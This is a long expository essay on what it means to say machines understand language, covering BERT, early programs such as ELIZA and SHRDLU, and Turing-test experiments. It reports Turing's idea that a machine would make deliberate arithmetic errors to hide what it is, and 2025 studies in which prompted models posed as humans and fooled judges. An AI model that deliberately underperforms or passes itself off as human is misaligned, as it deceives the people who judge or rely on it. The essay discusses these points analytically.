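# What "understanding" means in claims that machines understand language

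## What is claimed when a machine is said to understand language

Claims that machines understand human language go back to the 1950s. Researchers, companies and journalists have made them about very different systems, and critics have dismissed many of them as hype. The disagreement is partly about what the systems can do and partly about the word "understand", which people on both sides often leave undefined. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know roughly how the systems work and exactly what is being claimed about them.

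### The field and its systems

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field of building computer systems that work with human language, for tasks such as translation, speech recognition and answering questions. Natural language understanding (NLU) is the part of NLP concerned with tasks that researchers think depend on meaning, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. NLU also refers to the long-term goal of building a machine that understands language. A team can therefore report progress in "language understanding" and mean only that scores rose on NLU tasks.

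Most current systems are built around a language model. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model, in the strict sense, as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", the model in the book's illustration assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. A program can generate text by repeatedly drawing a word according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness".

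The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. In pretraining, a program feeds the network text, checks what probability it gave to the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. The usual measure of error is minus the logarithm of the probability. If the next word was "all", giving it a probability of 0.44 produces an error of about 0.82, and giving it 0.08 produces an error of about 2.53. Training reduces the average error over the whole body of text, which was more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters.

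Nobody has to label this text with grammar or facts, but a model that has learned some of either will predict better. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", which a model can best complete if it has the name Virginia Woolf available. Prediction also depends on context, which nearly all current models handle with a network design called the transformer. In a transformer, the list of numbers standing for each token takes in information from other tokens. The numbers for "bat" may at first carry features of both sport and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

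A model fresh from pretraining continues text, which is not quite the same as being helpful, so developers train it further. They train it on instructions paired with good responses, use people's ratings of its outputs to make the preferred kind more likely, and train it to write out intermediate steps on problems whose answers can be graded. Many models also take in images and sound, converted into tokens. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) warns against picturing the later stages as a filter added to a text predictor, because instruction training and human feedback change the same parameters that pretraining set. An argument about systems that have only predicted text therefore does not automatically apply to a current chat model.

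Text by itself is form, the observable side of language, such as letters, sounds or signs. Meaning is what people use form to convey. It includes conventional meaning, which is what an expression contributes in every context given its language, and communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to convey by using the expression on a given occasion.

### Two claims about BERT

In 2018 Google researchers released the language model BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues 2018). They hid 15% of the tokens in each passage and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides. The larger of the two main versions had 340 million parameters and set records on eleven NLP tasks. Two years later, *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller 2020) argued that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, and cited passages about BERT as examples of hype. A claim is hype in this sense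 if it goes beyond its evidence, so whether a passage is hype depends on what it claims. Both passages below can be read in two ways.

In the BERT paper, Devlin and colleagues trained a network to fill in blanks and gave it a second exercise meant to produce "a model that understands sentence relationships". The network received two stretches of text and had to tell whether the second followed the first in the original. Half the time it did, as when a man goes to a store and then buys a gallon of milk. The other half of the time, the second was a random stretch from elsewhere in the collection, such as a remark that penguins are flightless birds. The final model was right 97% to 98% of the time.

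The phrase "understands sentence relationships" can be read as a technical term, meaning that the model does well on this exercise and perhaps that the exercise helps on other tasks involving pairs of sentences. Its literal meaning is that the model grasps how one sentence bears on the next, whether as its cause, its explanation or an objection to it. The paper notes that its "sentence" may be any continuous span of text, but includes no similar note about "understands".

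In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested what models learn from BERT's sentence exercise. They suspected that a model could pass by noticing a change of topic, since a sentence about milk fits with one about a store and a sentence about penguins does not. They devised a harder exercise in which the model sees two consecutive stretches of text from the same document and must tell whether their order has been swapped. They then trained three otherwise identical models, one with no sentence exercise, one with BERT's and one with their own, and tested each on both exercises.

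| Sentence exercise in training | Accuracy on BERT's next-sentence test | Accuracy on the sentence-order test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Next sentence (BERT's) | 90.5% | 52.0% |
| Sentence order | 78.9% | 86.5% |

The model trained on BERT's sentence exercise was no better at putting two passages in order than the model trained with no sentence exercise, and both were close to guessing. Lan and colleagues concluded that the exercise had taught the model only to recognize topic shifts. They used a smaller design of their own rather than the original BERT, but the exercise was the same, so it seems safe to infer that the result applies to BERT too.

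Later results also weakened the claim on its technical reading. Devlin and colleagues had found that dropping the exercise cut accuracy from 88.4% to 84.9% on a task of matching questions with sentences that answer them. Other groups later found the benefit unreliable and left the exercise out, and in the ALBERT comparison it raised the average score on other tasks by only 0.2 points. Still, the technical claim was at least proportionate to its evidence. The claim was hype if taken literally, because a model can get its score by matching topics, which makes the score very weak evidence that it grasps how sentences relate to each other.

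The other passage is from the company's marketing. Google's *Understanding searches better than ever before*, a 2019 blog post, announced that BERT would improve one in ten English searches in the United States, and gave examples meant to demonstrate its "ability to understand the intent behind your search". The best is "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa". The old system returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. With BERT, the word "to" affected the results, and the search returned pages for Brazilians going to the United States.

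The technical claim, that the ranking of results now responds to small words and word order it used to ignore, is modest and believable. Taken literally, "intent" implies more, that the system works out what the person typing wants. Google cannot show that with a handful of examples it chose itself. To its credit, it also published a failure, in which the system was asked what state is south of Nebraska and offered a community called "South Nebraska".

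### Which system, and understanding of what

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by cognitive scientists, a philosopher and a computer scientist, expresses a claim of understanding as "a system S understands a target T." People usually specify neither S nor T with much care, but whether the system counts as understanding can depend on both.

S can be a whole class of systems, as in "Language models understand language," which covers even models nobody has built yet. The Nebraska blunder is evidence against one 2019 product but only weak evidence against the class. Likewise, a brilliant answer from one model does not show that the others understand language. A claim about one trained model is easier to test, because its parameters stay fixed while people use it. S can also be a model together with its tools. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connects a language model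 to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test on which models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Anyone who credits GeneGPT with understanding genomics has to say whether they mean the model alone or the model plus the databases.

Chen and colleagues also allow S to be a model and a person taken as one unit. This makes sense in light of cases such as a 2024 trial that Lin describes, in which doctors with access to the model GPT-4 did only 2 percentage points better at diagnostic reasoning than doctors using conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 working alone beat the conventional group by 16 points. In a follow-up, doctor and model each assessed the case separately and the model then wrote a synthesis. Doctors using this routine reached 82% to 85%, against 75% with conventional resources, though by Lin's account the model had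 not changed. S can be even harder to identify in commercial products, where what looks like one model may pass queries between several.

The target, T, must be specified with the same care. In the Brazil query, T could be the grammar, where "to usa" marks the destination, or the meaning of the words, including what a visa is and who issues it. It could also be the intent of whoever typed the query, who may be the traveller, a cousin in Boston expecting a visit, or a travel agent checking a rule. Better search results are decent evidence about the grammar but rather weak evidence about the intent. The answer also depends on T in the ALBERT table's results. For a single trained model, it is yes if T is "whether two passages share a topic" and no if T is "which of them comes first".

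### A table and a formula

People who agree on S and T can still disagree about whether S understands T, even when they have seen all the test results. Chen and colleagues show this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time.

LOOK-UP is a table. Someone has recorded how far an object fell in one second, in two seconds and so on, and the program returns the matching entry. On a certain test it is right 83% of the time. EQUATION instead computes the distance *d* from the time *t* with a formula from Newtonian physics,

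*d* = 0.5 × *g* × *t*²,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds this gives 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, and real objects fall through air, so EQUATION can be less accurate than a table of real measurements. On the same test it is right 76% of the time.

A scientist whom Chen and colleagues call Dr Benchmark might say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply than EQUATION, because it scored higher. Dr Decode might favour EQUATION, because its formula captures how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP's table merely lists cases. They accept the same scores and the same descriptions of the two programs, but disagree about how performance relates to understanding. Dr Benchmark thinks performing well is at least part of what understanding consists in, while Dr Decode thinks it is only evidence, which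 usually accompanies understanding but can mislead.

Law exams show why it matters whether a test score constitutes understanding or is evidence of it. A high mark on the bar exam helps to license a human lawyer, mostly because people with such marks tend to have legal knowledge, experience and the ability to handle new cases. GPT-4 has scored within the top 10%. If that mark constitutes legal understanding, then GPT-4 understands law, but if the mark is evidence, somebody has to check whether GPT-4 also has the qualities that usually accompany it in people. GPT-4 has no experience of practising law.

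Dr Benchmark has a better reply than pointing at the 83%. Researchers who use a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, want to know about some wider ability and rarely care about those particular items. If both programs are asked about a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns roughly 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP returns nothing useful if it has no such entry. Someone who holds that understanding is a matter of performance can therefore favour EQUATION, provided that performance includes new cases. But no finite run of tests determines how wide the ability is. Good predictions for a vacuum might show an understanding of falling objects, or only of medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum.

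The two scientists represent the two core accounts that Chen and colleagues distinguish. On an ability-based account, understanding consists in what a system can do. On a model-based account, it consists in having the right internal representations or algorithms. Someone who holds either account may add a causal-history requirement, that the system's abilities or representations arose through a suitable connection to what they are about. They may also add an experience requirement, that the system have relevant conscious experience.

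The additions can change the ranking of the two programs. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct link to actual falling objects, while the example leaves open where EQUATION came from. Someone who cares about causal history might then say that LOOK-UP understands something narrow, such as how far objects fall under the conditions measured, but has no understanding of gravity. The experience requirement gives no obvious way to rank the programs.

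Lin grants current language models "functional understanding" in bounded domains, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies them the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. These claims don't contradict each other, because "understanding" means something different in each.

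## Programs that were said to understand language before neural networks

Before neural networks, most programs that handled language ran on handwritten rules. Anyone can read those rules and see how they produced an impressive answer, which nobody can yet do in full for a model with billions of parameters. This makes the older claims of understanding unusually easy to check. Most of them were true in some sense, but usually a much narrower one than the public assumed.

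### The Georgetown-IBM translator

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English in front of the press. The operator, who knew no Russian, typed a Russian sentence in Roman letters, and the printer produced "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." In a front-page New York Times story, *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, Plumb (1954) wrote that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device could store.

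The system had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, reconstructs how they worked. Each entry was a Russian word, stem or ending with at most two English translations and some numerical codes. For example, the program split "ugla" ("of the angle") into the stem "ugl-" and the ending "-a". The stem could mean "coal" or "angle", and it had the code 121, an instruction to check the next entry for a 221 (use the first translation) or a 222 (use the second). The ending had the code 222, so the program chose "angle". The ending also had an instruction to print "of" before the noun.

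That rule at least follows Russian grammar, since the word for "of coal" has a different ending. Other rules were fitted to the sentences in the demonstration. The program translated the verb "yavlyayetsya" as "appears" or "constitutes" depending on a code attached to the word just before it. Paul Garvin, the Georgetown linguist who wrote the rules, gave "Vladimir" the code for "appears" because in one sentence Vladimir "appears for work late in the morning". He gave "understanding" the code for "constitutes" because in another, international understanding constitutes an important factor in politics. The program would therefore have translated the verb as "appears" after "Vladimir" even where "constitutes" was correct.

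Leon Dostert, who led the project at Georgetown, said the experiment had established that "meaning conversion" by machine was feasible. He forecast that it might be achieved in important areas of several languages within "five, perhaps three, years", and guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. He also said that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other, and compared the demonstration to the Wright brothers' first flights at Kitty Hawk. The newspapers repeated the comparison, but their coverage took its tone from his forecasts.

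The dictionary held only the words that the chosen sentences needed, and those sentences included no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Hutchins thinks the claim that the system could translate was basically fair for the chemistry sentences, because with more entries the same rules could have handled others of the form "X is produced from Y". He thinks it was not fair for the sentences about politics, law and Vladimir, because Garvin had written codes specifically to get those sentences translated correctly. The demonstration attracted money, much of it from the CIA. The enlarged Georgetown team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

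Twelve years later a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, known as ALPAC, assessed the results of the funding. Its report, ALPAC (1966), concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect". When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful output in 1962, people had to correct it, and the result cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary human translation. The report also cited a study that compared how well people read Russian papers in three versions: a human translation, raw output from a US Air Force system, and the same output corrected by an editor. The figures below are relative to the human translation.

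| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, edited output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, edited output | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

The report's sample translations of an article on space biology show the problem. One system turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", because the Russian name literally means "little sea pigs". Another rendered the Russian for "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words have both meanings. A reader easily picks the right one because the article is about biology, but a rule that checks a code on the neighbouring word cannot use that fact.

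ALPAC printed some of the 1954 sentences after these samples and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the committee judged systems that faced real text by comparing them with a demonstration meant to impress. The objection is mostly fair, though ALPAC did say that the 1954 text was "simple, or selected". The report also quoted Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, who had written that the work had hit "a semantic barrier" and that adequate translation would come only when the machine could "understand" what it was translating, adding that he meant exactly that word. The committee favoured continuing such research as science, but not as a way to get better translations soon. Funders acted on the poor short-term prospects. According to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*, funding stopped abruptly, although some support continued,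 and the National Science Foundation then ignored machine translation until 1985.

### ELIZA

ELIZA, a conversation program by the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, differs from the other programs because its author was trying to persuade people not to be impressed. Its best-known script imitated the kind of psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) shows how the program would handle the sentence "It seems that you hate me".

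Given the sentence "It seems that you hate me", the program scans for keywords and finds "you". It then tries a template attached to that keyword, which consists of any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". This splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule builds the reply by discarding the first part, printing the stock phrase "What makes you think I", adding the third part, and finishing with "you", which gives "What makes you think I hate you". The program never looks up "hate", so if the user had typed "It seems that you florp me", the same rules would have produced "What makes you think I florp you".

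When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA usually printed something like "Please go on", but it could also reuse an earlier remark. In the published conversation, a woman mentions early on that her boyfriend made her come to the session. Much later she says only "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her attend. This is probably the most perceptive-looking line in the exchange, and ELIZA produced it because "Bullies" contained no keyword.

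Weizenbaum had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for asking, supplies the background knowledge and insight, and credits the therapist with them. Some users were hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but knowing it was a machine did not prevent the effect. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) describes how his secretary, who had watched him build the program, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. People now call this tendency the ELIZA effect. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain why people who chat with current systems come away thinking them intelligent.

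The claim that ELIZA understood its users was false. Weizenbaum wrote that one of the program's main objectives had been to conceal its lack of understanding. He proposed a better test than keeping a conversation going: whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears. For example, if a man says he is unmarried and later mentions his wife, a listener could infer that he may be widowed, divorced or confused. ELIZA could not draw such conclusions because it discarded nearly everything the user typed.

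In 1967, Weizenbaum claimed that programs like his new version of ELIZA, which could store facts and do arithmetic, had "understood what they were being told". In one exchange, a user told the program how to compute the areas of some shapes and that the radius of a ball was 10, then asked for the ball's area. The program asked whether to treat the ball as a circle. When the user said no, it asked about a sphere, and when the user said yes, it gave the correct answer of about 1,256.6. Weizenbaum argued that understanding is always relative to a purpose, that people never understand one another completely, and that we feel understood when someone asks relevant questions and then solves our problem.

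This account treats understanding as an ability, which makes the claim defensible for a few sentences about geometry. It is still strange to make that claim about the ball, because the program had no information that ruled out a ball being a circle. If the user had agreed that it was one, the program would have used the circle formula and returned about 314.2.

### SHRDLU

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, had the best claim to understanding of any program in this period. It controlled a simulated robot arm on a screen showing a table, a box and some coloured blocks and pyramids. Users typed commands, questions and statements in fairly ordinary English.

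In the program's published dialogue, the first command is "Pick up a big red block." The parser, the part that works out grammatical structure, finds a verb where a subject would normally be and treats the sentence as a command. It then groups "a big red block" as the object of "pick up". Other routines turn that phrase into a search for something that is a block, is red and is big. Since the phrase begins with "a", any such object will do. The program searches a database that records what every object is and where it stands, and finds a match.

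The program's goal is now to hold that particular block. Its procedure for grasping requires the top of the block to be clear, but a green block, which the user never mentioned, is sitting on it. Clearing the top becomes a new goal, so the program finds a free space, moves the green block there and then lifts the red one. Finally, it updates the database and prints "OK".

The next command in the dialogue is "Grasp the pyramid." The word "the" implies that only one pyramid could be meant, but the scene contains several, so the program replies that it does not know which one. The program could also handle sentences that most people can't follow on first reading. *SHRDLU the Robot*, an annotated version of the dialogue, includes the question "Does the shortest thing the tallest pyramid's support supports support anything green?", which the program answered correctly in under twenty seconds.

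In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd described SHRDLU as a system for "the computer understanding of English". Its central idea was that grammar, meaning and reasoning have to work together. Other researchers had built programs for a single component of language, and Winograd (1973) set out to replace that approach in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*. *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, a retrospective essay, calls the optimism that followed SHRDLU completely incorrect but not naive. That seems right. A program that moves an obstacle without being told to, and asks which pyramid you mean, gives the kind of evidence of understanding that we accept from people.

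Within the blocks world, the claim holds up well on either of the core accounts. SHRDLU responded appropriately to new combinations of words by consulting an internal model of the scene. It also passed Weizenbaum's test of drawing valid conclusions. But the blocks world is unusual because one person can write down everything there is to know about it. In the dialogue, the user says which blocks he owns, and SHRDLU correctly answers questions about them. Nothing in the program connected owning with buying, lending or stealing. It used "own" only as a label attaching some blocks to the user, so it would have worked just as well if the word had meant "dislike".

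Even within its blocks world, SHRDLU was less robust than it looked. Winograd later told an interviewer that he had worked through the famous dialogue line by line. He said a question close to one in the dialogue would probably have worked, but he had never tried to make a program that other people could sit down and use.

The method did not spread to larger subjects either. Within a few years Winograd had stopped work on SHRDLU, begun a new system on different principles, and described the old one in a lecture as belonging to the "first generation". His doubts had deepened by 1986, when he and Fernando Flores argued in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* that people interpret language against a background of shared practice that nobody could fully write down, and that speaking means taking on commitments, as in promising. On their view, nobody makes a promise when a program prints "I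 promise". If they were right, SHRDLU would not have understood language even if its blocks world had been larger.

### Scripts and stories

Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, tried to supply some of the missing background. If someone says "John went to a restaurant, ordered lobster, paid the bill and left", listeners assume that John ate lobster, although the speaker never said so. In the 1970s, Schank and the social psychologist Robert Abelson proposed that people fill such gaps with scripts, which are stored sequences of events for familiar situations.

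Their restaurant script had roles (customer, waiter, cook), props (table, menu, food, bill) and scenes (entering, ordering, eating, paying, leaving). It also listed starting conditions, such as the customer being hungry and having money, and results, such as the customer having less money. A program called SAM applied such scripts to stories. In the lobster story, "went to a restaurant" would call up the script and put John in the role of customer. "Ordered lobster" would match the ordering scene and make lobster the food, and "paid the bill" would match a later scene. The program would then fill in the usual steps between ordering and paying, in which a waiter brought the lobster and John ate it, so it could answer a question about what John ate.

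This is a real inference that neither ELIZA nor the Georgetown system could have made. Schank's group said that such programs understood stories. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle challenged that claim with a famous argument that giving the right answers is not enough for understanding. A more practical difficulty was that somebody had to write each script, and the script covered only what its author had foreseen. If John proposes to his girlfriend over the lobster and she cries, a program using the restaurant script cannot work out why.

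FRUMP, a program that Gerald DeJong wrote in Schank's group, had this difficulty with real news. It skimmed wire stories using simplified scripts that listed a few things to look for in each type of event, such as the place and the number of people killed in an earthquake. When one story reported that the Pope's death had shaken the western hemisphere, FRUMP summarized it as an earthquake in which the Pope had died. One would expect this from a program that matches words to slots. The story contained a shaking, a location and a dead person, and FRUMP had no way to detect that the result was absurd.

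TALE-SPIN, another program from the group, had trouble in the opposite direction. Written by James Meehan, it made up stories by giving characters goals and working out what they would do. In one early story, an ant named Henry fell into a river, and the program reported that gravity had drowned. Meehan had represented falling as gravity moving Henry to the river, which put gravity in the river too. The program concluded that gravity drowned because it had no legs to climb out with and, unlike Henry, no friend to pull it out.

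The claim that these programs understood stories was therefore true, at best, only of stories that followed a script somebody had already written, and only when the program happened to choose the right script.

### Wishful mnemonics

FRUMP stood for "Fast Reading Understanding and Memory Program". In 1976, before FRUMP was finished, the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized this kind of naming. Programmers label the parts of a program with mnemonics, short names that remind them what each part is for. McDermott pointed out that AI researchers tended to name parts after what they hoped the parts would do, and he called such names "wishful mnemonics". A researcher might call a procedure UNDERSTAND and soon believe, with no evidence but the name, that the program understood things.

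His remedy was to give the procedure a name like G0034 and then see whether anyone could still be persuaded that it carried out some part of understanding. He also suggested renaming the General Problem Solver, a famous early program whose name, he thought, had caused a lot of needless excitement, to "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

The test works well on the programs above. If FRUMP's earthquake script is renamed "list 12", the claim becomes that the program copies a place and a number of deaths into a summary when certain words appear. That is useful, but nobody would call it understanding earthquakes. SHRDLU does better because its description remains impressive without the flattering names. With its routines renamed, it still has a procedure that turns "a big red block" into a search, finds the right object and clears the way to it.

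McDermott's test cannot show that a program lacks understanding, because a name is not evidence either way. A program that did understand English could have a main procedure called G0034. The test only requires the person making the claim to give evidence other than the name. It also applies to the names of exams. Højer and colleagues, who cite McDermott, note that researchers have a long tradition of evaluating "understanding" and "reasoning". If a set of questions has "understanding" in its title, a program that scores well on it seems to understand, whatever the questions measure.

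### The turn to scored tasks

By the 1980s the hand-written approach had run into practical problems, because every new subject needed new rules and the rules interacted. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (Popescu-Belis, 2026) describes these problems in speech recognition, where speakers vary and neighbouring sounds alter one another in ways that people found almost impossible to write down. Researchers turned to statistical systems, in which one component estimated which sounds the speaker had made, another which words could correspond to those sounds, and a third, the language model, which sequence of words was most likely.

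These early language models worked mainly by counting. To estimate the probability of "cells" after "red blood", a program divides the number of times "red blood cells" occurs in a large collection of text by the number of times "red blood" occurs. Real systems also needed a way to handle sequences that were missing from the collection. Counting is quite effective against the sort of error that ALPAC collected. English writers use "cells of different tissues" far more often than "cages of different fabrics", so a translation program that uses the counts will choose the first phrase without being given any information about biology.

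Statistical models dominated the field from the 1990s. Frederick Jelinek, who led speech recognition research at IBM, reportedly said that performance improved whenever he fired a linguist.

American government agencies, which paid for much of the research, began to organize it around shared tasks, in which every team received the same data and the organizers scored the results so that systems could be compared. One example was the Message Understanding Conferences, which began in 1987. At the third, in 1991, systems processed news reports about terrorism in Latin America and filled in a form for each attack, with slots such as the date, the place, the perpetrators and the target. The organizers compared these forms with an answer key that people had filled in. They scored each system on recall, the share of the correct entries that it found, and precision, the share of its own entries that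 were correct. If the answer key has ten entries, and a system fills in eight and gets six right, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%.

Hidden test sets and scores helped the field a good deal. A team could no longer choose its own test sentences, as Dostert and Garvin had. Hutchins mentions a notorious 1961 demonstration at which a company's system translated passages from *Pravda* beautifully, but the demonstrators refused every request to try another Russian text. A hidden test set prevents this. Scores also let researchers detect small improvements and add them up, and funders could tell whether a system had improved since the previous year without relying on anyone's enthusiasm.

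But filling in forms about terrorism is not understanding messages, despite the conference's name. A system could do well by learning which phrases usually come just before a victim's name. This is fine for many purposes, and an analyst who wants a database of attacks may not care how the program fills it. The loss was that mainstream research gradually dropped Winograd and Schank's question of what a program would need in order to understand texts in general, because there was no score for it. Popescu-Belis sees hardly any analogy between counting word sequences and human linguistic ability, and thinks the science and the technology of language have drifted apart ever since.

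The word "understanding" remained in use after this change. In the 1970s it had referred to a hypothesis about how a program worked, but by the 1990s it often referred to a category of test. When neural systems later began to match people on such tests, headline writers took the word in its older sense.

### Do the old failures count against today's systems?

People have announced machine understanding for seventy years, and the announcements have repeatedly turned out to be exaggerated. This history is a good reason to look closely at any new announcement. But concluding from it that the latest claims are probably exaggerated too is a weak argument about what current systems can do, because it doesn't account for why the old programs failed.

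Most of these programs failed outside their domain because a person had to write every entry, rule or script, and there were far too many subjects to cover. A current language model acquires most of what it uses from training on trillions of words, so any serious defects it has are unlikely to come from a script that nobody had time to write. A critic who says that a chat model is "just ELIZA" is claiming that it slots the user's words into ready-made sentences without processing what they mean. We know that was true of ELIZA because Weizenbaum published the rules. Finding out whether anything like it is true of a chat model requires tests and studies of the model itself.

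ELIZA showed in 1966 that people can feel understood by a program that does not even look up the verb in their sentence, and this is still true. The feeling of being understood is therefore poor evidence about any system, including one that does understand. Examples chosen by the people selling a system are also poor evidence. Although the technology was different, Google's handful of improved searches in 2019 had the same weakness as the sentence about Vladimir.

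The sceptics' record is mixed as well. ALPAC was right that good machine translation was not close, though it added that nobody could guarantee this. Yngve made the bolder claim that adequate translation would have to wait for a machine that understands. Statistical methods, and then neural networks, have since made machine translation an everyday tool. Either these systems understand what they translate, in whatever sense Yngve had in mind, or adequate translation does not require that kind of understanding.

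## Whether the right behaviour is enough

People usually find out whether someone has understood them by continuing the conversation. Some argue that the same standard should apply to machines, so a system that uses language well enough understands it. Opponents reply that a system could produce every sentence a competent speaker would and still understand nothing. Both sides had made their main arguments by 1981, when no program could hold an open-ended conversation, so nearly all of those arguments are about hypothetical machines.

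### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing asked "Can machines think?" but refused to answer by defining "think". He argued that if common usage settled the word's meaning, the question would have to be answered by an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with one about a game.

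In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen man and woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version that later became standard, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

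Typed messages keep the machine's body and voice from influencing the interrogator, and Turing saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin. The interrogator can ask about almost any subject. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and gets 105621 after about thirty seconds. The correct answer is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he says that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

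Turing admitted that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose the imitation game, so losing proves little. He was interested in a machine that could win. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this means the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, nobody could know that anyone else thinks, but in practice we assume that they do.

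Turing also pointed out that examiners already use a form of the imitation game, the oral exam, to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagined a machine that has written the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" and has to defend it. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical winter's day rather than a special one like Christmas.

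This exchange is still the best argument for the view that behaviour is enough. If a student answered like that, it would be hard to name anything about the line that she hadn't understood.

### The demand for new cases

The ability-based account that Chen and colleagues describe applies Turing's idea about thinking to understanding. They trace it partly to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that the meaning of a word is its use. On this view, someone understands "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different contexts, whatever is going on in their head. Chen and colleagues also describe a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. Most of us would hesitate to say that this person understands the law, which suggests that a representation in the head contributes little to understanding unless it affects what someone does.

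A parrot can perfectly repeat what it has learned, so modern versions of the account require good performance on cases the system has not met before. The philosopher James Woodward explains grasping something as being able to answer questions about what would happen if things had been different. Turing's examiner asks this kind of question when he swaps "summer's" for "winter's", and a machine that had only memorized the poem could not answer it. The same requirement counted against LOOK-UP, the table of falling distances.

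### The Turing test in 2025

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the three-party game with current language models. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that 126 undergraduates took part in one experiment and 158 people recruited online in another. Jones and Bergen randomly assigned each participant to be a judge or a human witness. Each judge had five minutes to chat with a person and a program on a split screen, and then had to say which one was human, how confident they were and why.

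The models received one of two prompts, or sets of instructions. One told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. The other also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. In a replication, 205 new participants had fifteen minutes instead of five. The table shows how often judges picked each model as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

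| Model | Persona, 5 minutes | No persona, 5 minutes | Persona, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 59% |

Judges picked ELIZA 23% of the time in the short conversations and 17% in the long ones. They picked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model included for comparison, 21% of the time.

By the usual standard, a machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which one is the person. All three models passed when they had the persona, and judges chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than they chose the people. Some readers take the pass mark from Turing's remark that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this was a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000. The prediction came true about 25 years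 late, even for the models without a persona. Judges facing GPT-4.5 in that condition were right only 64% of the time.

The result doesn't seem limited to English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) predicted that Finnish judges would do better than chance at spotting a model in Finnish. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The sample is small, but it doesn't support the prediction.

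These passes are evidence of a real ability. To pass, a model has to stay coherent for up to fifteen minutes on subjects a stranger picks, which ELIZA could not do. ELIZA also did slightly worse when judges had more time, while LLaMa did just as well. Anyone who thinks current models do what ELIZA did should explain why judges identify ELIZA as a machine but not these models.

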